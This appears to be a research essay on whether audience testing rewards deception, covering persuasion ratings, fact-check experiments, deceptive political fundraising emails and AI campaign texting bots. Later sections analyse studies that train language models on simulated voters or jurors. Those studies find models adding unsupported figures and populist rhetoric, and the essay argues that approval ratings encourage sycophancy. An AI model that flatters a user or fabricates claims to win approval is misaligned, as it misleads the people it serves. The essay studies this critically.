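Pollsters who ask how convincing a message is assume that the highest-rated message would also change the most minds. The communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe checked this assumption in a 2018 review of 151 pairs of messages, mostly from research on health and other public campaigns, that had data on both ratings and actual persuasion. The message that people rated as more persuasive actually persuaded more in 58% of the pairs.

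O'Keefe couldn't statistically distinguish 58% from the 50% expected from guessing. With 151 pairs, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 66%, so ratings may carry a little information. O'Keefe also examined 35 studies where he could rank the messages by both ratings and effects. The average correlation between the two rankings was −0.05, effectively zero.

Dillard, Weber and Vail had defended ratings as valuable for developing campaigns, citing a much stronger correlation. Their paper, *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness* (2007), combined 40 results and found an average correlation of 0.41 between how persuasive people judged a message to be and measures of how far it had influenced them. O'Keefe replies that this correlation compares people, whereas a campaign needs to compare messages.

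The two can diverge widely. For example, suppose a campaign shows two ads to voters who already lean toward its candidate and to voters who don't.

| | Rating by leaning voters | Their shift | Rating by other voters | Their shift | Average rating | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ad A | 8 | 3 points | 3 | 0 points | 5.5 | 1.5 points |
| Ad B | 7 | 4 points | 2 | 1 point | 4.5 | 2.5 points |

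Ratings and shifts correlate at 0.87 across the four groups because the leaning voters both rate the ads highly and shift more. But the campaign would pick ad A based on its ratings, even though ad B persuades more.

O'Keefe suspects that something like this happens in practice. Many studies have found that people who already favour what a message advocates rate it as more effective. Smokers who have tried to quit rate anti-smoking ads more highly than committed smokers do, and people who have had a vaccine prefer the messages that promote it. These people are also more likely to change their behaviour later, whether or not they see the ad. On this view, a persuasiveness rating depends much more on the rater than on the message.

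Campaigns that rely on ratings can therefore waste their effort. *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors* tested four short messages about COVID-19 from a larger set that people had rated. Some of the four had been rated more persuasive than a standard public health message, but in randomized tests none consistently did more than the standard message to increase people's intention to follow COVID-19 guidelines.

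Results for commercial advertising are similar. In one set of paired ads, copy tests, which collect consumers' reactions to an ad before it runs, identified the more effective ad 57% of the time, and people with some advertising expertise did so 55% of the time. Predictions based on a checklist of published persuasion principles were right 75% of the time, which suggests that an ad's effectiveness is at least partly predictable. But effectiveness here meant next-day recall, and people can remember an ad without being persuaded by it.

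Measured attitude change seems to be a much better guide. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (2021), also by O'Keefe, compares results across 317 studies of 22 ways to vary a message. The version that did more to change attitudes generally did more to change intentions and behaviour too. This may not hold for every kind of persuasion, since recent chatbot experiments found no correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on behaviour.

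Because of the gap between ratings and persuasion, a language model that learns from ratings of persuasiveness may not become much more persuasive, which limits one way it could learn to spin. But if ratings partly reflect whether the rater already agrees, they do little to prevent sycophancy. When a campaign shows the same ad to a mixed audience, agreement from one side and disagreement from the other largely cancel out. An assistant answers one person at a time, so the easiest way for it to get a high rating is to work out what that person thinks and argue for it.

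### What voters do when they learn that a claim is false

A false claim loses a candidate support only if voters learn that it is false and hold it against the candidate. Ordinary message tests don't help voters learn that a claim is false. Fact-check experiments give them the correction, so researchers can isolate how voters respond to it.

*Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?* reports two such experiments, which Brendan Nyhan, Ethan Porter, Jason Reifler and Thomas Wood ran during the 2016 US presidential campaign. One concerned Donald Trump's statements about crime in his Republican convention speech, and the other concerned a claim about jobs he made in a debate. In each experiment, a randomly chosen group read a fact-check written like a news story. Their factual beliefs became more accurate, even among Trump's supporters, but the researchers found no measurable change in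 how people felt about him.

One false claim may be too few to affect how voters feel about a politician. Briony Swire-Thompson and colleagues tested this in *They Might Be a Liar But They're My Liar*, using statements by Republican and Democratic politicians. Participants rated a set of true and false statements, learned which were which, and then rated the statements and the politician again. When the set contained equal numbers of true and false statements, people stopped believing the false ones but felt no worse about the politician. When false statements clearly outnumbered true ones, they felt very slightly worse about politicians of both parties.

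Oscar Barrera, Sergei Guriev, Emeric Henry and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya also measured how much support a candidate gained from false claims. During the 2017 French presidential campaign, they recruited 2,480 voters and randomly divided them into four groups. One read misleading statements about refugees by the far-right candidate Marine Le Pen, another read official figures on the same subject, a third read both and a fourth read neither. Le Pen's statements substantially raised support for her. Adding the official figures corrected people's knowledge but didn't undo the gain in support. The figures didn't reduce her support when people read them alone, either. The researchers suspect that any mention of the subject, true or false, made immigration more prominent in voters' minds.

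These results show that fact-checks don't cause a collapse in support, but they don't rule out a modest penalty. Barrera and colleagues had roughly 620 people in each group, so a simple comparison of two groups could reliably detect a difference in support only if it was about 7 percentage points or more. Campaigns choose between ads whose effects differ by half a point, so a 1-point penalty would matter a great deal to that choice, but an experiment of this size would usually miss it.

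Coppock, Gross and colleagues (2023) had far more data in *Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections and Misinformation*. They ran eight panel experiments in the last two months of the 2020 US campaign, showing people false claims and fact-checks and questioning them again later. They call the effects on attitudes "minuscule" and put them at under a quarter of a point.

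That figure came from a programming error. The code pooled all eight panels instead of comparing only people in the experiment on each claim, so respondents who had never been shown the claim diluted the effect. *Errata for Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections* gives the corrected results for all 17,629 participants. False claims lowered feelings toward the people and institutions they were about by 0.74 points on a feeling thermometer, which normally runs from 0 to 100, and fact-checks raised those feelings by 0.80 points. Both effects are statistically significant, and an independent audit in June 2026 arrived at the same numbers.

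Fact-checks still changed beliefs about thirteen times as much as they changed feelings, whereas the published figures implied a factor of fifty-five. The 0.80-point change in feelings was nearly as large as the effect of the average campaign ad in the 2020 presidential race, which moved favourability by 1.0 point.

By the same comparison, the false claims did about as much damage to their targets (0.74 points) as an ordinary ad would be expected to do, which doesn't suggest that false messages have a large built-in advantage. But the comparison is loose, because it sets short claims against polished videos in different samples, and the standard error of 0.31 leaves room for an advantage or disadvantage of half a point. Coppock, Gross and colleagues also measured feelings about the person a claim concerned, so the effects they found for false claims and corrections don't show whether voters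 punish whoever spread the claim.

These experiments show that voters penalize a candidate only slightly, if at all, even after learning that a claim was false. Ordinary message tests don't include corrections, so there is little reason to expect any penalty in them beyond what viewers' own knowledge produces. None of the experiments tests the covariance condition directly, which would require comparing the votes won by true and false messages for the same candidate, matched for topic, tone and length.

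### How long corrections last and how far they spread

A correction can protect voters only while they remember it. Coppock, Gross and colleagues originally reported that 66% of the effect on beliefs remained after a week and 50% after more than two weeks. In their errata, they lower the one-week figure to 49% and withdraw the later claim, because the corrected estimate of 34% can't be distinguished from zero. Only one of the six corrections they followed for that long still had a detectable effect. If fact-checkers correct a campaign's false claim two months before polling day, the campaign might reasonably expect most voters to have forgotten the correction by then.

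Correcting one claim may also leave the wider impression intact. Carey et al. (2024) describe conflicting results from fact-checking claims of election fraud in the United States. In one experiment, fact-checks of specific claims did not increase people's overall confidence in elections, while in another, fact-checks of several of Trump's claims about the 2020 election made people more confident in that election.

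More thorough information may work better. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans’ Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) reports an experiment with 871 Republicans before the 2024 election. The information made them more confident in US elections generally and more likely to believe that the 2020 and 2024 elections were free of widespread fraud, and the change lasted two weeks. Partisans can evidently accept unwelcome facts on a subject close to their political identity. So disbelief is probably not the main reason candidates keep their support after a fact-check. Many voters seem to accept the correction and still prefer the candidate, perhaps because they care more about policy or party than about any single statement.

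### Warning legislators about fact-checkers

Politicians may fear fact-checks more than the voter experiments suggest they need to. Before the November 2012 elections, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler ran a field experiment on nearly 1,200 state legislators in nine US states where the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact was active. They sent a random third of the legislators a series of letters warning that a bad rating could damage their reputation and chances of re-election. The rest received either no letters or letters that didn't mention this threat.

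Nyhan and Reifler then searched PolitiFact's ratings and news coverage for the rest of the campaign. About 1% of the legislators who had received the warning got a negative rating or had their accuracy publicly questioned, compared with nearly 3% of the others. The relative reduction is large, but the outcome was so rare that the estimate depends on a couple of dozen legislators. The lower rate could also mean either that warned legislators became more truthful or that they said less that a journalist would bother to check.

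If the warning did make legislators more careful, it did so without changing how voters reacted to their messages. The letters gave legislators more reason to fear the consequences of a falsehood after publication, when a reporter might look into it. A message test ends before then, so the score used to choose an ad doesn't account for that risk.

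## The record of campaigns, from poll-tested language to fundraising appeals

A politician who learns that voters dislike a policy can change the policy or describe it differently. Either can raise approval, but only changing the policy gives voters more of what they want. Preference training has the same ambiguity, since raters may reward a better answer or one that only sounds better.

### Crafted talk

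The political scientists Jacobs and Shapiro argue in *Politicians Don't Pander* (2000) that American politicians mostly change how they describe a policy rather than the policy itself. In what they call "crafted talk", a politician chooses a policy out of conviction or to please party activists, then uses polls and focus groups to find the words, symbols and arguments that will make it popular. Jacobs and Shapiro quote two consultants, the Republican Frank Luntz and Bill Clinton's pollster Dick Morris, who agreed that politicians "don't use a poll to reshape a program, but to reshape your argumentation".

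They mainly study Clinton's attempt to reform health care in 1993 and 1994 and the programme that House Republicans pursued under Newt Gingrich in 1995 and 1996. For health care, they follow the debates inside the White House and Congress, press coverage since the mid-1970s and changes in public opinion. They conclude that ideology, personal preference and the demands of allies shaped Clinton's plan, and that officials used polls to decide how to present it.

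Crafted talk rarely argues for a policy on its merits. Politicians repeat a theme so that people will judge the policy by it, which researchers call priming. For example, Republicans talked about "big government" to remind people of their unease about government. Even if such a message contains no false statement, Jacobs and Shapiro count it as manipulation if it leads people to opinions they wouldn't hold with the best available information. The mayor's leaflet about new clinics is manipulative by that standard.

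The tested language often failed. Support for Clinton's health plan fell by roughly 20 percentage points between September 1993 and the following summer, and Gingrich's Republicans also promoted policies that most Americans didn't want. Jacobs and Shapiro blame overconfidence in crafted talk. They find that crafted talk works better for opposing a proposal than for promoting one, because opponents only have to raise doubts and news coverage magnifies disagreement.

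A reviewer in the Claremont Review of Books argues that Jacobs and Shapiro's own evidence weakens their thesis. After the Democrats' defeat in 1994, Clinton moved toward the middle of public opinion on welfare and the federal budget, so opinion apparently changed policy as well as presentation. Jacobs and Shapiro acknowledge that politicians become more responsive shortly before a presidential election, but the reviewer considers this a major qualification. The reviewer also complains that they barely discuss Congress's deliberations on the health plan, which leaves open whether the plan failed on its merits. Finally, the reviewer asks why crafted talk is a problem if politicians can't move opinion as well as they think. Part of the answer is that a message can mislead people without winning the argument, and politicians who overrate crafted talk will keep using it.

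Luntz's 2002 memo to Republicans about environmental language applied audience research to a factual question. He recommended saying "climate change" instead of "global warming" because it sounded less frightening. One focus group participant had said "climate change" sounded like a trip from Pittsburgh to Fort Lauderdale. Luntz also wrote that voters believed scientists disagreed about warming and would change their views if they thought the science was settled. He advised Republicans to keep stressing the lack of certainty, although he conceded that the scientific debate was closing against them. He later disowned this advice.

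"Climate change" is an accurate term, so it would pass a check for false statements. The emphasis on doubt was misleading, and audience research contributed to that emphasis by identifying the belief on which public opinion depended. The memo is good evidence of how a pollster chose words, but focus group remarks can't show how many people those words persuaded.

### The political email corpus

Fundraising emails leave a much larger written record than strategy memos. *Manipulative tactics are the norm in political emails* (Mathur et al., 2023) analysed more than 300,000 emails from over 3,000 campaigns and organisations in the 2020 US election cycle. A bot signed up for the mailing lists, according to Deceptive Patterns, a website about manipulative design. The study measured six tactics that senders use to get people to open an email. Three deceive the recipient through the email interface,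 and the other three use curiosity or pressure. The examples in the table are invented.

| Tactic | Example | Deceives through the interface? | Use by the median active sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake conversation | The sender field reads "Maria, me (2)", as if the recipient had already replied | Yes | 5% of emails for these three tactics |
| False reply or forward | The subject begins "Re:" or "Fwd:", but there was no earlier message | Yes | |
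| Obscured sender | The sender field reads "Account notice" instead of naming the campaign | Yes | |
| Withheld information | "You won't believe who just called" | No | 37% of emails for these three tactics |
| Sensationalism | "It's all over" | No | |
| Urgency | "Two hours left" | No | |

If someone subscribed to ten lists that each sent one email a day, and every sender used the tactics at the median rate, they would get an email with a deceptive sender or subject line about every other day, and nearly four emails a day that relied on curiosity or pressure. Typical senders therefore used outright deception through the interface in a minority of their emails, though manipulation in the wider sense was routine.

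These figures describe how senders got emails opened and don't count false claims in the body of the emails. Mathur and colleagues warn that opening an email can expose people to more deception, such as misleading promises that another donor will match their gift.

The researchers also collected emails at several locations in the United States, which let them detect A/B tests that a single inbox would not reveal. They found that senders used A/B testing to refine the manipulative tactics. But only the senders could see how many people opened each version, so the corpus can't show how often the more deceptive version got more opens.

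### What the donations paid for

In *The Mothership Vortex* (2025), the political scientist Adam Bonica used public filings to trace money raised through fundraising messages. He examined a network of political action committees (PACs, organisations that raise money to influence elections) linked to the Democratic fundraising firm Mothership Strategies. The network had raised about $678 million from individual donors since 2018. It paid $159 million of this to Mothership and $22.5 million to a company that delivers text messages. At most $11 million, or 1.6%, reached candidates, campaigns or national party committees.

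The 1.6% is too low as a measure of political benefit, because a PAC can also help a candidate by spending money itself. One PAC in the network reported paying $19 million for canvassing, and adding that alone raises the share to 4.4%. Micah Sifry, in *Bad News and Good News on the Fundraising Front* (2025), suggested that counting independent spending might bring it to 8% or 9%, though End Citizens United, one of the PACs, disputed figures behind that estimate. In *The Mothership Vortex: A Quick Update*, Bonica gave 10% to 20% as a very generous estimate.

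Mothership called the analysis "completely inaccurate" in a statement that Sifry reproduces. The firm said it had directly raised over $400 million for campaigns and PACs, and had passed most of the money it received to other vendors, including advertising companies. If so, Mothership's own income was well below $159 million. But the money it passed on still didn't reach a candidate, so the reply doesn't change the $11 million figure. The reply would matter more if the vendors had used the money to persuade voters instead of soliciting more donations.

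Other reporting finds high fundraising costs. Sludge (2025) reported that Save Democracy PAC raised $6.6 million in the 2023–24 election cycle and paid $3.4 million of it to Mothership. The New Republic's *Democrats Text You for Cash. Most of It Never Buys Ads* (2026) puts the cost of fundraising at $65 of every $100 that Democrats raise by text.

These figures bear on accuracy because of what the messages lead donors to expect, though none of them is a count of false statements. An appeal might say, "The Senate is within reach. Please give $15 tonight." Each sentence could pass a fact-check, but a reader would reasonably expect most of the $15 to help win a Senate seat.

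In August 2026 Bonica published a wider investigation covering 145 Democratic-aligned PACs and more than 300 million donation records, which he matched to voter files to estimate donors' ages. About 138,000 people, less than 1% of Democratic donors, had each given to these PACs at least 100 times. Their average age was 75, and they supplied almost half of the $1.4 billion the PACs had raised since 2017. The Nation (2026) quotes his finding that users aged 65 and over received 70% to 85% of the impressions from fundraising ads by the largest of these PACs.

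The age gap partly reflects Bonica's method, which used high concentrations of older donors and of very frequent donors as two of the signs of such PACs. Mothership's lawyers replied that older Americans are more engaged in politics and better able to give. Lawyers for Progressive Turnout Project, which belongs to the largest network of PACs that Bonica found, disputed how he had classified the network's spending. Even by their count, its fundraising costs were $177 million, about 45% of the more than $390 million it raised. Bonica put the costs at $249 million. Much of the difference comes from Facebook ads that the PAC classed as organising and Bonica classed as fundraising. Bonica (2026) says in *The Bulwark Killed an Investigation into Political Fundraising Spam* that lawyers for both groups pressed the news site not to publish the investigation.

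The concentration of giving also affects what an A/B test measures. If a few people supply half the money, a test that counts dollars gives their reactions half the weight, no matter how many subscribers delete the message in disgust. The test will favour wording that works on repeat donors, including those who can't easily recognise a false deadline, even if the sender isn't targeting older people.

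### ActBlue's rules

ActBlue processes donations for Democratic candidates and progressive groups, so it can restrict what fundraisers say before donors spot a falsehood. In August 2025 it banned outside groups from falsely implying that a candidate had endorsed them. It also banned false claims about voting records, memberships and matching programmes, and fundraisers must document a matching programme if ActBlue asks. Josh Nelson had helped organise an open letter demanding reform. *ActBlue Rolls Out Policy Changes to Crack Down on 'Bad Actors'*, in Campaigns & Elections, quotes him as saying that the changes fell short of the letter's demands but could protect many donors "if strictly enforced".

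Matching claims show the most direct sign of an effect. ActBlue's *Our Progress on Account Use Policy Enforcement* explains that a group may no longer take one small donor's $25 and present it as a match for another's. In the two weeks after the November 2025 election, fundraisers created 92% fewer new matching forms than the average for previous cycles. However, this is ActBlue's own count over a short period after an off-year election. It also covers only donation forms, so it would miss a false promise of matching in an email that links to an ordinary form.

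ActBlue has since screened more groups before they can raise money and given donors more information. By the end of March 2026 it had refused 63 organisations, according to its *Protecting the Movement* (2026). It announced a badge for forms that send money directly to a candidate's campaign in *Reinforcing Trust* (2026), and extended badges to party organisations and PACs in *Building Trust with Clarity* (2026). ActBlue also reports the number of its enforcement actions in its updates.

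| Update | Groups brought into compliance | Groups under active monitoring | Groups permanently removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| August to November 2025 | 44 | 96 | 16 |
| November 2025 to March 2026 | 24 | 72 | 27 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 18 | 84 | 7 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 57 | 82 | 9 |

The table shows ActBlue's activity, so a rise in any column could mean either more deception or better detection. Bonica found that donations to the PACs he studied were 33% higher in the four months after the new rules than in the same months of 2023. The rules may still have worked, since political giving as a whole may have grown, and the PACs may have raised more money with fewer false claims. Measuring the rules' effect on accuracy would require checking the claims in a sample of messages from before and after August 2025.

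ActBlue says in its current policy that it enforces the ban on unauthorised use of a candidate's name or image mainly in response to complaints from the person affected or from confused donors. A deceptive appeal could therefore win an A/B test and go out to the whole list before anyone complains.

### Testing, incentives and imitation

Deceptive fundraising could have spread because it raised more money in tests. But consultants might also have favoured it because of how campaigns pay them, or campaigns might have copied it from one another without much testing.

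Blue State, a consultancy that works on online fundraising, wrote after the 2020 election that the messages in people's inboxes often come from heavily optimised campaigns. As an example, it said Donald Trump's campaign raised its promised donation match from 200% earlier that year to 1,000% just before the election. Blue State thinks these matches were almost certainly not real, given the limits on campaign donations. The increase suggests that the promises were losing their effect, as mild profanity had for the Obama team. But a campaign could also raise its promises without testing them, because receipts were falling.

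Testing is also common where nobody has alleged this kind of fraud. The Week's *'Do not ignore'* reports that Britain's Labour Party often sent up to four versions of an email during its 2019 membership drive and compared figures such as open rates and reading times. Being able to test messages evidently doesn't determine which messages a campaign will write.

Bonica at first assumed that a long series of A/B tests had produced the strange style of Mothership's messages. In *Spam PACs Raise Money by Deceiving Seniors*, he abandons that view after reading about scams aimed at older people, because the resemblance seemed too close for an algorithm to have produced by chance. The resemblance is weaker evidence against testing than he suggests, because fraudsters also keep whatever makes people pay. Fraudsters and fundraisers who each selected messages by the money they brought in could independently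 arrive at similar wording.

Published A/B results could help show whether a lie raises more money than the truth, but the best-known example doesn't test this. In the Obama campaign's test, the subject line "I will be outspent" was worth nearly five times as much as "Thankful every day". Because the test compared a warning with an expression of thanks, the result suggests only that alarm raises money. A better test would send the same email with a false donation-match offer, a genuine one and none. If the false offer raised no more than the genuine one, testing would give campaigns no reason to invent a match when a real one was available.

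Consultants' pay probably matters too. According to The New Republic, they get paid whether candidates win or lose, which gives them little reason to care how much of the money reaches a campaign. But this explains why they try to raise large sums better than it explains why they send false messages. Consultants paid out of the money they raise would send honest appeals if those raised more.

Even a campaign that employs no consultants can gain from deception if other campaigns bear part of the cost. Blue State points out that committed supporters are often on several lists and that, once worn out, they blame fundraising emails in general. Suppose a campaign tests two drafts on equal groups of subscribers, and each person who gives up on political email would otherwise have given $1 more to this campaign and $4 more to others.

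| | Honest draft | Draft with a false deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Raised immediately | $10,000 | $12,000 |
| People who give up on political email | 200 | 1,000 |
| Net gain to this campaign | $9,800 | $11,000 |
| Net gain to all campaigns together | $9,000 | $7,000 |

A campaign that chooses between drafts with an A/B test that counts donations will pick the one with the false deadline, even if it also counts its own future losses. Only someone responsible for all the campaigns' email lists would choose the honest draft. ActBlue is in an unusual position because it serves thousands of campaigns and is harmed when donors stop giving to any of them.

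Mothership's history suggests that imitation also played a part. Its founders had been senior digital staff at the Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee, the party's campaign arm for the House, where they helped pioneer the high-volume style before founding the firm, according to *The Mothership Vortex*. Consultants' fees therefore can't fully explain where the style came from. Bonica also heard from PACs that had stopped using Mothership, and according to *The Mothership Vortex: A Quick Update*, the same methods continued after they changed firms. Testing may still have influenced campaigns that imitated others, since a campaign that copies a successful email also copies the result of any test that selected it.

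On the available evidence, testing is more likely to have refined deceptive tactics than to have created them. Mathur and colleagues observed the refinement directly, while the claim that tests first led campaigns to deceive rests mainly on practitioners' accounts. Someone in a campaign has to write a false promise to match donations before the campaign can test it. Language models may differ because they can produce a false claim by mistake, which training can then reward without anyone having proposed it.

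### AI in the 2026 midterms

During the 2026 midterms, some campaigns used language models to write to voters and learn from their replies. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes chatbots that text with voters, using campaign-approved material and instructions on how to engage them. The chatbots can hold thousands of conversations a day, record what people care about and, in some cases, try to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia who used them, told CBS News that he was "personally pretty against AI" but wanted voters to feel heard.

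Companies train bots to sound like a candidate, find out what each voter wants and use the answers to shape future messages, according to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026). Some people in the political texting industry expect this to transform campaigning, while others think texts are too limited and annoying for AI to improve them much.

This feedback is looser than preference training because a voter's answer can change the next message without changing the model. It could still encourage selective presentation. If a voter says she worries about taxes, the bot can send her the candidate's most appealing promise on taxes and leave out the spending cuts that would pay for it. Researchers have gone further by training models directly on the choices of simulated voters.

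A texting bot also works in private, as an assistant does, so rivals can't easily expose a misleading message. It can show each voter different parts of the approved material, so two voters could form opposite impressions of the same candidate. A fact-checker would learn of this only if the voters shared their messages.

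## Training models on the choices of simulated voters

Training a model on voters' choices takes thousands of comparisons, and few campaigns could pay real people to make them all. Researchers instead prompt a language model to react as particular voters or customers would, which costs much less, and use its choices as the feedback signal. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models this way to write campaign speeches, sales pitches and social media posts. They report that the trained models generally won more votes, sales and likes but also made more unfounded claims, even though they were instructed to stick to the facts.

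Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?* traces the title of El and Zou's paper to an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. The essay uses Moloch, a god said to have demanded child sacrifice, as a symbol of competition that drives everyone into a race to the bottom. But in El and Zou's training, the competitors are two drafts by the same model, so the procedure is closer to message testing than to an election.

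### How the training worked

El and Zou took the biographies of congressional candidates from a public database and used 1,024 for training and another 1,024 for evaluation. They separately trained two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. For each training biography, the model wrote two drafts of a one-paragraph campaign speech, with instructions to "stay faithful to the biography while making it as compelling as possible."

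OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then played 20 voters, each with a short life story. Some were film characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each voter read both drafts, wrote down some thoughts and chose one. The prompt said that two candidates were running, although both drafts described the same person. The voters never saw the candidate's biography, so they couldn't check either draft against it.

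The draft with more votes became training data. In the simpler of the two training methods, rejection fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate the winning draft, and the losing draft is thrown away. If a is the biography and m is the winning draft together with the reasoning the model wrote before it, training minimises the loss

L(RFT) = − average of log π(m | a)

where π(m | a) is the probability that the model would write m after reading a. The loss falls as the winning drafts become more probable.

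The other method, text feedback, adds the task of predicting what the voters thought:

L(TFB) = L(RFT) − λ × average of Σ log π(tᵢ | a, m₁, m₂)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two drafts, tᵢ is the comment written by voter i, and the sum runs over all 20 voters. The weight λ was 1. Unlike a vote, a comment can identify the phrase that won a voter over. But this method also trains the model on a large amount of text written by GPT-4o-mini. El and Zou acknowledge that the model might pick up stylistic cues from this text, and that a simulated audience might prefer its own style.

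Neither method uses a reward model. Both resemble Han and colleagues' method of training on the best of four replies, with simulated voters choosing the best one.

### What counted as disinformation

A larger model, GPT-4o, checked the speeches for two kinds of misbehaviour. It flagged a speech for "disinformation" if the speech contained any number, statistic or other quantitative claim that was not explicitly in the prompt. It flagged a speech for populism if the speech used charged language such as "take back" or "the system is broken".

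The disinformation question can flag accurate claims and miss invented ones. One biography in the experiment credits the Republican David Kustoff with overseeing most of a series of trials that sent a senator "and 12 other defendants" to prison. A speech that mentioned 13 convictions in those trials would be correct, but a strict grader would flag the new number. A speech that invented an endorsement from a police union would pass, because an endorsement isn't a number. It is therefore more accurate to call what GPT-4o counted "added figures".

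Populist language needn't be false. In El and Zou's example, an untrained model called a candidate a "powerful defender of our Constitution", while the trained models wrote of "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution". El and Zou count such language as misbehaviour because it oversimplifies issues, erodes trust in institutions and divides people. The trained models' wording could be spin or a fair summary of what an angry candidate believes.

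El and Zou had people check 20 messages for each detector. On election disinformation, GPT-4o caught eight of the ten messages that people considered violations and wrongly flagged none of the other ten. Twenty messages are too few to establish the error rate for a rare behaviour. If GPT-4o wrongly flagged 3% of clean speeches, it would have a 74% chance of flagging none of ten clean ones, yet these mistakes would make up more than half of a measured disinformation rate of 5%.

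### The election results

El and Zou had the trained and untrained models write speeches for the 1,024 evaluation candidates, and the simulated voters chose between them. A win rate of 50% would mean that training had made no difference.

| Model and method | Win rate against the untrained model | Speeches with added figures, before and after | Speeches with populist language, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
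| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | 5.70% → 6.97% | 26.7% → 30.0% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 53.0% | 5.70% → 7.23% | 26.7% → 29.9% |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 54.2% | 5.08% → 6.41% | 23.0% → 24.5% |
| Llama, text feedback | 54.9% | 5.08% → 6.41% | 23.0% → 25.0% |

The paper's abstract, which also appears in the listing for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, combines results from different models into a trade-off that no single model produced. El and Zou write there that a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. The gain is from Llama trained with text feedback, but both increases are from Qwen trained with rejection fine-tuning, which gained only 2.4 points. Llama's disinformation rose by 26.2% and its populist rhetoric by 8.5%, so the abstract doesn't exaggerate the rise in disinformation.

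The relative increases also reflect small absolute changes. Llama's 26.2% increase is a rise from about 52 speeches with added figures before training to about 66 after, out of 1,024. If the speeches are treated as independent samples, this difference is 1.3 standard errors (z = 1.3), and researchers usually want about 2 before ruling out chance. Qwen's increases give z of roughly 1.2 and 1.4. Combining the two models gives 1.7 for rejection fine-tuning and 1.9 for text feedback, so the evidence is suggestive but just short of the usual standard. Pairing the speeches by candidate might make the comparison more sensitive.

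El and Zou report one trained model for each combination of method and task, so readers can't tell how much a second training run would differ. They describe their results as robust because they ran each detector three times and got similar answers, but this repeats only the grading. The grading also varied somewhat between runs. GPT-4o flagged between 5.27% and 6.25% of the untrained Qwen's speeches, and that gap equals most of the increase attributed to rejection fine-tuning.

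These results don't rule out the effect. Llama's increase amounts to a 1.28-fold rise in the odds of an added figure. In the earlier example, reliably detecting a similar rise, 1.3-fold, took roughly 4,000 messages on each side. With 1,024 on each side, an effect the size of Llama's would reach statistical significance only about a quarter of the time.

### The social media results

The social media experiment worked the same way, except that the model wrote posts based on CNN and Daily Mail articles instead of biographies, and simulated users chose which of two posts to like. The model's instructions were to write posts that would get the most likes while staying faithful to the facts. The experiment produced both the paper's clearest evidence for the effect and some evidence against it.

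With text feedback, the share of Qwen's posts containing added figures rose from 1.66% to 4.79% (z ≈ 4), an increase that chance is unlikely to explain. Rejection fine-tuning raised it to 3.97%. Llama's share fell from 7.78% to 6.64% with rejection fine-tuning and to 5.53% with text feedback (z ≈ −2).

Training multiplied Qwen's odds of adding a figure by 3.0, from 1.66/98.34 to 4.79/95.21, and Llama's by 0.69, from 7.78/92.22 to 5.53/94.47. If selection produced both changes with β equal to 1, the odds formula from the theory of selection implies that the simulated users would have preferred a post with an added figure 75% of the time when Qwen wrote the posts and 41% of the time when Llama did.

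The same audience could react in both ways, because the covariance condition depends on the drafts each model writes. Llama's added figures may have tended to appear in its clumsier posts. An example from El and Zou suggests how Qwen's errors might have become more common. An article on a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, reported that at least 78 people had died. The untrained model's post gave no number, the post written after rejection fine-tuning gave 78, and the one written after text feedback gave 80. Users may well have rewarded exact figures, and a model that gives more figures has more chances to get one wrong.

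But selection alone does not easily explain the size of Qwen's rise. If 1.66% of drafts contain an added figure, at most 3.3% of pairs contain such a draft. Only about 33 of the 1,024 training pairs would have offered a choice between a post with an added figure and one without. Even if users always preferred the added figure, a model that perfectly imitated the winners would add figures to at most 3.3% of its posts. Sampling error could account for the gap between 3.3% and Qwen's 4.79%. Otherwise, training must have changed something more general, such as how often Qwen mentions figures or how carefully it copies them.

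El and Zou compare their trained models only with untrained ones. A useful control would be to train the same model on drafts chosen at random. If added figures became equally common, the cause would be fine-tuning itself rather than the audience's preferences.

### A second simulated audience

In an appendix, El and Zou repeat the experiments with voters described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they live in a city or the countryside. The trained models won by larger margins than before, with win rates between 54.0% and 57.1%. But added figures in the speeches did not increase on average, so the models evidently didn't need to invent figures to win more votes. Added figures fell by 12.0% for Qwen with rejection fine-tuning, but rose by 7.9% for Qwen with text feedback and by 2.0% for Llama with each method.

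Populist language increased in all four cases, by 14% to 25%. Qwen's increases have z-scores of roughly 2.5 to 3, making them statistically the strongest election result in the paper. El and Zou suggest that populism appeals to people of all backgrounds, whereas the rhetoric behind added figures may persuade people with particular worldviews, which a demographic profile leaves out.

The appendix also shows roughly how much these rates vary without training. The speechwriter's prompt doesn't mention the audience, so an untrained model should score about the same in both experiments. Yet the untrained Qwen added figures to 5.70% of its speeches in the first experiment and about 6.6% in the second. That 0.9-point difference is more than half the rise that El and Zou attribute to training. On social media, the untrained Llama scored 7.78% in the first experiment and 5.86% in the second, so its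 apparent improvement may largely reflect a starting rate that was high by chance.

Qwen's rise on social media is better supported, since text feedback again raised the rate to 4.79%, this time from 2.70%. Rejection fine-tuning lowered it slightly, to 2.38%. Both methods train the model to imitate the posts that users preferred, so text feedback's extra task of predicting users' comments may have done more damage than the selection of posts.

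### Longer training on a simulated listener

El and Zou trained their models with a single pass over the winners of one round of selection. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) have since optimized harder in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, using reinforcement learning, which scores new arguments throughout training.

Their experiment used 1,221 criminal trials held at the Old Bailey in London between 1674 and 1913. The trained model plays the prosecutor and has a list of the evidence. A larger model plays a juror who can't see the list. The prosecutor makes three arguments, and after each one the juror states the probability of a conviction. The reward is the rise in that probability, plus a small bonus for using the right format. Because the evidence is listed, a grader can identify any kind of fabrication, an advantage over El and Zou's search for numbers.

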